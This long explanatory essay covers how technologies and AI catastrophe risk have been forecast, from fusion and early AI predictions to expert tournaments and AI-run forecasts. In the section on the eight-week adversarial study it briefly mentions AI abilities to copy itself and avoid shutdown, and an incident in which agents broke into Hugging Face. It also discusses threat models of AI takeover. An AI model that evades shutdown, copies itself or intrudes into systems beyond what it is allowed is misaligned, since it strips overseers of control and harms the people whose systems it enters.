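People did try to develop fusion power. Physicists knew by the 1930s that fusion powers the sun, and the hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could set it off. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The missing part was the engineering needed to keep a gas hot and dense enough, for long enough, to give out more energy than it takes in.

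In December 2022, an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fusion fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules back. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no fusion power station yet supplies electricity. In a 1976 US government plan, the dates for fusion power depended on funding, and with low enough funding a practical plant might never arrive. Actual budgets soon fell well below those in the faster versions of the plan, so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from bad forecasting and how much from funding that fell short of what the forecasts assumed.

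### Sixty years of forecasts about AI

Early AI researchers knew that intelligence was possible because human brains produce it. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

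They were extrapolating from a few striking successes, such as a program that had proved 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook. But they had no measured trend to extend, and the successes didn't show how much harder the remaining problems were. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, nearly 40 years after the prediction. Simon's deadline for machines that can do any work passed in 1985, and no AI system yet does nearly all valuable work.

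The roboticist Hans Moravec did extrapolate from a trend, the falling price of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would match this by 2030. He had no theory of how the software would work, but he expected researchers to find it as they got access to faster machines. In 1998, he argued that AI had previously improved at about the same pace as the machines available to researchers.

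The hardware arrived early. By 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do more than 10 trillion simple calculations a second. Moravec was also broadly right that AI would advance once researchers had that much computing power, but he was much less accurate about the order in which abilities would appear. In *Robot* (1999) he expected machines to reach the level of a lizard around 2010, a mouse around 2020, a monkey around 2030 and a human around 2040. AI learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could find its way around an unfamiliar house as well as a mouse can. Moravec could use the trend in computing power to predict roughly when AI would advance, but not which abilities would come first.

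Mathematics is the best recent test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said that an early set of these problems would probably resist AI for several years at least. When Epoch AI launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

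Most forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a test of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, and it was 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Around the same time the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

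Yudkowsky's 16% fell short of predicting the result, but it was seven times the superforecasters' figure. He had no account of how an AI would find the proofs, only a general view that AI can improve in sudden jumps. Other people who expected rapid progress relied on measurements showing that language models got steadily better with more computing power and data, and on companies' willingness to pay for both. An important part of the mechanism became widely known only in 2024, when companies showed how much models improve if training rewards them for long chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer.

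People who asked for the mechanism first were therefore at a disadvantage here. But the superforecasters had access to the same curves, and a trend is little use to forecasters who don't expect it to continue.

### How past futurists have scored

Famous cases can't give a success rate, but several people have tried to score whole sets of predictions:

| Forecaster | Predictions scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
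| Arthur C. Clarke | 277 | 47% right |
| Isaac Asimov | 52 | 44% right |
| Robert Heinlein | 60 | 32% right |
| Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (1967) | 100 | About 80% right in computing and communications, under 50% in other fields |
| Ray Kurzweil (1999, about 2019) | 105 | About 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |

The research firm Arb scored the three science-fiction writers in 2022. The figures leave out predictions it found ambiguous or nearly right. With only 52 predictions, chance could easily move Asimov's score by 10 points, so the difference between his score and Clarke's may not be meaningful. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated Kurzweil's predictions and couldn't decide about the remaining tenth.

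We can't use these rates to tell who was the better forecaster, because some predictions are much safer than others. Predicting that computers will get smaller is much safer than predicting a colony on the moon by a given year, and anyone can raise their score by making more of the safe kind. The forecasters also usually didn't give probabilities, which we would need to judge a low rate. Someone who is right 32% of the time about things they called 30% likely is doing very well.

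The comparison within Kahn and Wiener's list is more useful, because the same two people chose all 100 items at the same time. Richard Albright published the scores in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He thinks Kahn and Wiener did so much better in computing and communications because steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in those fields in 1967. They did not know how engineers would build the chips of 1999. This is some of the best evidence that a measured trend can support a prediction when the mechanism is unknown, although it comes from one list, and computing may have been an unusually fortunate field.

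### Selection and a fair reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases whose success rate we use to judge a new one. Most people build theirs from memory, which favours cases that make good stories. Suppose 20 out of 200 forecasts made without a known mechanism came true, and writers later retell 18 of the successes and 9 of the 180 failures. A reader who collects these stories will find that 18 out of 27, or 67%, came true, when the real rate is 10%.

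People also remember mistaken doubts about a technology better than correct ones. Writers on flight often quote Newcomb's mistake, but the same article describes an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists who called this absurd faced ridicule. They were right, but they are rarely cited as evidence that experts can recognise an impossible technology. Newcomb was also right to warn against arguing "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible."

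A fairer reference class would start from lists made before the outcomes were known, such as Kahn and Wiener's 100 items or every red cell in one edition of the roadmap. One group would record what each forecaster had in place of a mechanism, without looking up the outcome. Another group would then judge the outcomes by rules written in advance.

Forecasts that share a cause should not count as separate successes. In the 2001 roadmap, many rows followed from a few "driver" rows such as half-pitch, so if a driver came true, a dozen other rows were likely to as well. Undated forecasts can succeed but never definitively fail, so Drexler's assemblers and fusion power belong in the class as "not achieved after 40 years" and "not achieved after 71 years". Leaving them out until somebody succeeds would inflate the success rate.

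### What can stand in for a mechanism

The cases so far don't make a fair reference class, since people picked them knowing how they turned out. They can still show whether the proposal at the start of this section is plausible:

| Forecast | Existence proof | Measured trend | Large funded search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley on flight, 1809 | Birds | No | No | Right, but after 94 years |
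| Chip half-pitch, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Two or three years late after about two decades |
| Clock speed, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Failed within about four years |
| Assemblers, 1986 | Ribosomes, in part | No | No | Not built after 40 years |
| Fusion power, 1955 | The sun and the hydrogen bomb | No | Yes, with uneven funding | No power station after 71 years |
| Simon on AI, 1965 | Human brains | No | No | Missed the 1985 deadline by decades |
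| Moravec on AI, 1988 | Human brains | Yes, for hardware | Not until later | Hardware early, abilities in a different order |

An existence proof seems to be good evidence that something is possible, but nearly useless for predicting when it will arrive. All the forecasters who relied mainly on an existence proof expected success far too soon. A measured trend is much better for predicting timing, but only for the quantity measured, and only while nothing else runs out. The effect of funding is harder to judge. It probably shortened the wait for chips, but fusion shows that decades of funded work may not be enough.

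Forecasts that AI will become more capable now have all three kinds of support. Brains exist, benchmark scores and computing power have followed measurable trends, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Anyone who rejects such forecasts only because nobody can say how the next ability will arise ignores a good deal of evidence.

The forecast that AI will take control from humans has less support. Nothing has ever taken control from a technological civilisation, so the nearest existence proof is humanity's rise over other animals, and Grace disputes how much of that was due to individual intelligence. No curve measures progress towards a takeover, and AI companies are paying for ability, not for loss of control. Greater ability may well lead to loss of control, but that claim needs its own argument. In 2001 the chip industry had an excellent record of shrinking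 transistors, but its experts wrongly assumed that clock speed would keep rising as transistors shrank.

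## How forecasters allow for the chance that the argument is wrong

The chip experts of 2001 were wrong about clock speeds because their reasoning left out the limit on power. Anyone who calculates a probability of AI catastrophe may have unknowingly made a similar mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) explains how to allow for that possibility. It argues that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability of the disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*.

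Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The law of total probability then gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Readers have to judge how likely the argument is to be sound, P(A), and how likely the catastrophe would be if it isn't, P(X | not A). Here, the *fallback* means that last probability.

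Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance of disaster is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

An argument's flaw can be in its theory, model or calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they ignored the effect of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 after one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Kelvin and the bomb designers both left out an important cause,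 so missing steps can make reassuring arguments wrong as well as alarming ones.

Ord and colleagues also looked at the safety case for an American particle collider, which put the risk of destroying the earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years, but correcting it lowered the estimated risk further. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a fallback estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong, as well as a level of trust in the argument.

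### Two arguments about AI and their fallbacks

Imagine a sceptic whose argument gives a 1% chance of AI catastrophe. A reader who trusts the argument 80%, and whose fallback is 10%, should arrive at

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Now take an alarming argument that gives 95%. Someone who trusts it 60%, with a fallback of 5%, should arrive at

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

Allowing for error raises the first estimate and lowers the second. In the sceptical case, 2 of the 2.8 percentage points come from the fallback, so the reader's answer depends more on what they believe if the argument fails than on the argument itself. Here is what happens if we change only the fallback:

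| Fallback | Sceptical argument, trusted 80% | Alarming argument, trusted 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 57% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 59% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 61% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 77% |

Whatever the fallback, the total after the alarming argument can't fall below 57% unless the reader trusts the argument less. Lower trust gives the fallback more weight. Suppose someone trusts each argument only 10%. With a fallback of 5%, they end up at 4.6% after the sceptical argument and 14% after the alarming one. With a fallback of 50%, they end up at about 45% and 55%. For this reader, the choice of fallback matters far more than which argument they read.

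Forecasters can reduce the weight of the fallback by finding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Physicists did this when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the earth. They made three arguments: such a black hole would evaporate; even a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good guide to the danger; and dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars we can see. Ord and colleagues think the three arguments together are much stronger than any one of them. Arguments about AI are harder to combine in this way because many depend on the same assumptions about how training shapes an AI's goals.

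### Where the fallback should lie

Ord and colleagues place the burden of proof on people who say that something is safe. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

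*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts that judge dangerous experiments. It mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough on its own to support a probability that small.

Ord and colleagues argue that this standard would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that, say, dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They see no plausible mechanism by which the pencil could do it, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. A possible mechanism would make one choice seem riskier than the other. People have described many ways AI could lead to disaster, but slowing AI down could also be dangerous, for example if a pandemic arrived that only advanced AI could have stopped.

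Sceptics often place the burden of proof on people who are worried about AI risk. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter pointed out that nobody has ever built superintelligence, a technology that could kill every human, or supply chains that run without people. Anyone predicting a break with the past therefore has to argue for it, while sceptics can point to the record. Another commenter thought that needing an argument weakened the worried side's position, because long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

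The fallback probability, which a forecaster uses if the argument is wrong, depends on the reference class. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects several reference classes as possible starting points for a forecast, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. In a 2023 essay, Scott Alexander compared two of them. None of about a hundred major inventions since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a fallback near 0%. But each time a more intelligent human species appeared, the earlier species died out, which suggests a fallback near 100%.

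The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change and that we should go ahead with AI anyway. In his reply, Alexander called the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. If astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching, it would be strange to conclude that there was nothing to worry about because nobody knew what the aliens wanted. He argued that someone who knew nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability, and that anybody who gives a lower number must have some other reason for it.

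This is a good reply to the inference from uncertainty to safety, but 50% isn't a natural default either. If we know nothing and split the probability evenly between outcomes, "AI kills everyone" gets 50% when the only other outcome is "AI doesn't kill everyone", but it seems to get 33% when we list three outcomes, such as extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the problem the doctors had with their lists of diagnoses.

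Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate how likely a risk is from what to do about it. In court, the burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A forecaster can't use it to choose a probability, because 1% is as much a claim about the world as 50%. But it is a sensible way to decide who must provide evidence before something potentially dangerous goes ahead. Someone who thinks a new drug is 97% likely to be harmless can still want the manufacturer to test it, and could take the same view of a new AI system.

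### Bates's distribution of risks

Ord and colleagues ask whether a whole argument is sound, while Alex Bates treats the probability of every step as uncertain in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation whose central estimate of the risk was 15%.

Bates asked people in online communities interested in AI risk about six steps similar to Carlsmith's premises, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Forty-two people replied. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, while their average answer when asked directly for the overall risk was 23.2%. The fourteen respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert differed from the whole group mainly on whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. They put the chance of this at 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for the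 whole group.

Bates then drew one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The results are skewed toward low values because one low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't raise it because none can be above 100%. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give about 1.3%.

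Bates's best estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. The geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) gives low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. Bates concedes that the ordinary average and the median are both higher, and that people could argue about which one gives fair betting odds.

The ordinary mean is the right one for betting or deciding what to do. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.2%, the geometric mean is 2%, but the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 10.1%. Someone who offered bets at 2% would lose money on average. Because Bates drew each answer independently, the ordinary mean of the results should be close to 18.7%, the figure the calculation started from.

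There is a 99.9% chance that the report's one-in-a-billion figure is right and a 0.1% chance that the true figure is one in a thousand. The ordinary mean of the two is about one in a million, as Ord and colleagues say. A geometric mean with the same weights is still about one in a billion, so it removes nearly all of the allowance for error.

The geometric mean also becomes zero if any of the results is zero. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% before the calculation, and the size of that adjustment can affect the result. For example, an answer of 0.001% would lower the estimate more than an answer of 0%.

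Other weaknesses affect the whole distribution. Bates says the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated. Drawing the answer for each step separately mixes optimists' answers with pessimists', which can make even the ordinary average too low, as the figures from Carlsmith's reviewers showed. The survey also measures how much people disagree, which may differ from how uncertain we should be. The model assumes that only one AGI is ever built.

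The lopsided distribution is still useful. If about half the plausible worlds have a very low risk and a few have a very high one, finding out which kind we live in is very valuable. Bates suggests preparing separate plans for the two kinds, and thinks studying whether people could contain a misaligned AI would help most to tell them apart.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can get a probability from the record of similar cases, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is available for AI, which leaves personal judgment. They say forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's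 (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026).

A good track record doesn't solve this, because it is weak evidence that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose two forecasters judge the same 100 unlikely events, and one gives each event a 1% chance while the other gives each 0.1%. If none of the events happens, that result had a 37% chance under the first forecaster's figures and a 90% chance under the second's. Someone who initially trusted both equally should now be only about 71% confident in the second, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

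Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that putting a number on such a belief can make it look like a measurement. They recommend policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. That is good advice where such policies exist, but some policies, such as halting the training of the most powerful models, have large downsides if the risk is low and large benefits if it is high. A government that decides against a halt is also relying on a judgment about the risk, even if it never estimates a probability.

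There is more reason to distrust probabilities given alone than forecasts that come with conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", but misreports Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which turns a claim about ten years into a much more alarming claim about four.

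The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving problems in virology. These estimates are still judgments, but a government can use them to decide which AI abilities to test for. There is no settled method for the larger risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists open questions about what rigorous modelling should look like.

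### The 2022 tournament and its first results

If argument and evidence could settle how large the risk is, people who discussed it for months should move closer to agreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its 169 participants included superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. They first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with rewards for persuasive explanations.

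The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Four months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

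| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but the experts were more accurate on every AI question. The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster in either group did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

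The Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The early results therefore favour the experts on the speed of AI progress but do not resolve the dispute about extinction. More recent evidence on speed also favours the experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

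People who gave a low estimate of the risk mainly because they expected powerful AI to arrive late should raise their estimate if progress speeds up. Faster progress matters less to people who expect powerful AI soon but think humans will keep control of it.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study recruited participants because they disagreed. It ran in April and May 2023 and was published in March 2024. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts on AI or related risks, worked with eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

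At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. The two sides mostly understood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well.

The two sides agreed about more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping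 the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The Forecasting Research Institute traced part of the gap to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. In terms of the formula, the sceptics trusted the alarming argument less and also had a much lower fallback, so no single piece of evidence about the argument would close the gap.

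One of the study's best questions was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the concerned participants would worry less if years passed without any. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the strongest such questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. By late 2026 there had been some alarming incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of the study's questions don't resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say which side the answers will support.

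### How a conditional tree picks its questions

A good question for settling a dispute must have an uncertain answer that matters. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change that probability substantially. They then asked what would change the interviewees' minds again if the first event had happened, and if it hadn't. The answers form a tree with a probability of extinction at the end of every branch.

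They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and ranked them by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer. A simplified version multiplies each possible change of mind by its probability. Take a forecaster who currently puts the risk at 3%:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
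| A plausible warning sign | 10% | 12% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| A shocking but very unlikely event | 0.1% | 60% | 2.94% | 0.1 points |
| Costly AI cyberattacks | 15% | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

In each row, the forecaster's estimates after the two possible answers must average to 3% when weighted by the probability of each answer. The shocking event would change the forecaster's estimate most if it happened, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is nearly pointless. The last row comes from an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's notes on its data, in which a forecaster called Eve thinks that cyberattacks have no bearing on extinction. Cyberattacks might still be a terrible problem, but learning the answer would not change her estimate of extinction risk.

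Eight superforecasters rated the questions. McCaslin and colleagues used the ratings to score how much each question's answer would tell someone about whether AI causes extinction, as a percentage of what they would learn by being told outright. The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffectual response. The second, at 3.6%, was about whether by 2030 AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The best of the popular AI questions on existing forecasting websites scored 0.28%.

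Among questions that resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That figure is rough because it comes from only eight raters, who made some of their forecasts very quickly. The exercise also recorded how people expected to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most useful, while the experts also valued questions about whether alignment was working, so a tree that would persuade one group might not persuade the other.

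If even the best question provides about 6% of the information that the final outcome would, much of the disagreement could last until it is too late to act on the answer. Several questions together would provide more, but less than the sum of what each provides alone, because the same underlying trends would affect many of the answers.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute handed the forecasting to AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median of forecasts from four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

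AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) had put similar questions to human experts in May and June, and had also asked them to assume that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid:

| AI catastrophe by | AIRO, September 2026 | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
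|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The models' risk estimates were higher than the experts' at every date. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models don't debate one another, so we can't measure persuasion, but their forecasts do include how new evidence would change their estimates. If AI capabilities six months later were higher than expected, at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, their estimate for 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%.

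AI models have earned some trust as forecasters, at least on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a small margin that could easily be chance. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the things AI has yet to prove it can do, and many of AIRO's most interesting numbers are conditional. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The four models also learned from much of the same human writing, including the debates described here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had worked separately.

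Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count, so these figures can't be compared directly with AIRO's 0.47%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. So superforecasters expect AI to cause harm, but doubt that the harm will grow to the point of ending humanity.

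### Harford's objection to trading numbers

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford says he thinks swapping estimates is a poor way to talk about the danger. He observes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped found the science of forecasting, made pundits more accountable by getting them to state a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see what happened. Harford notes that this works less well when the outcome is everybody's death. He still sees some value in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, because we can observe those losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks.

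Harford's deeper complaint is that even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful. He retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Much of that power went into laptops and game consoles, and Harford thinks the company would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer.

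A p(doom) has the same weakness, because it leaves out what the person expects to happen. Two people who both say 10% will think they agree if they share only that number, even if one fears an AI that escapes from a laboratory during training and the other fears that companies will gradually hand over control of the economy. The first might want inspectors in the laboratories, and the second might want laws about what an AI may own.
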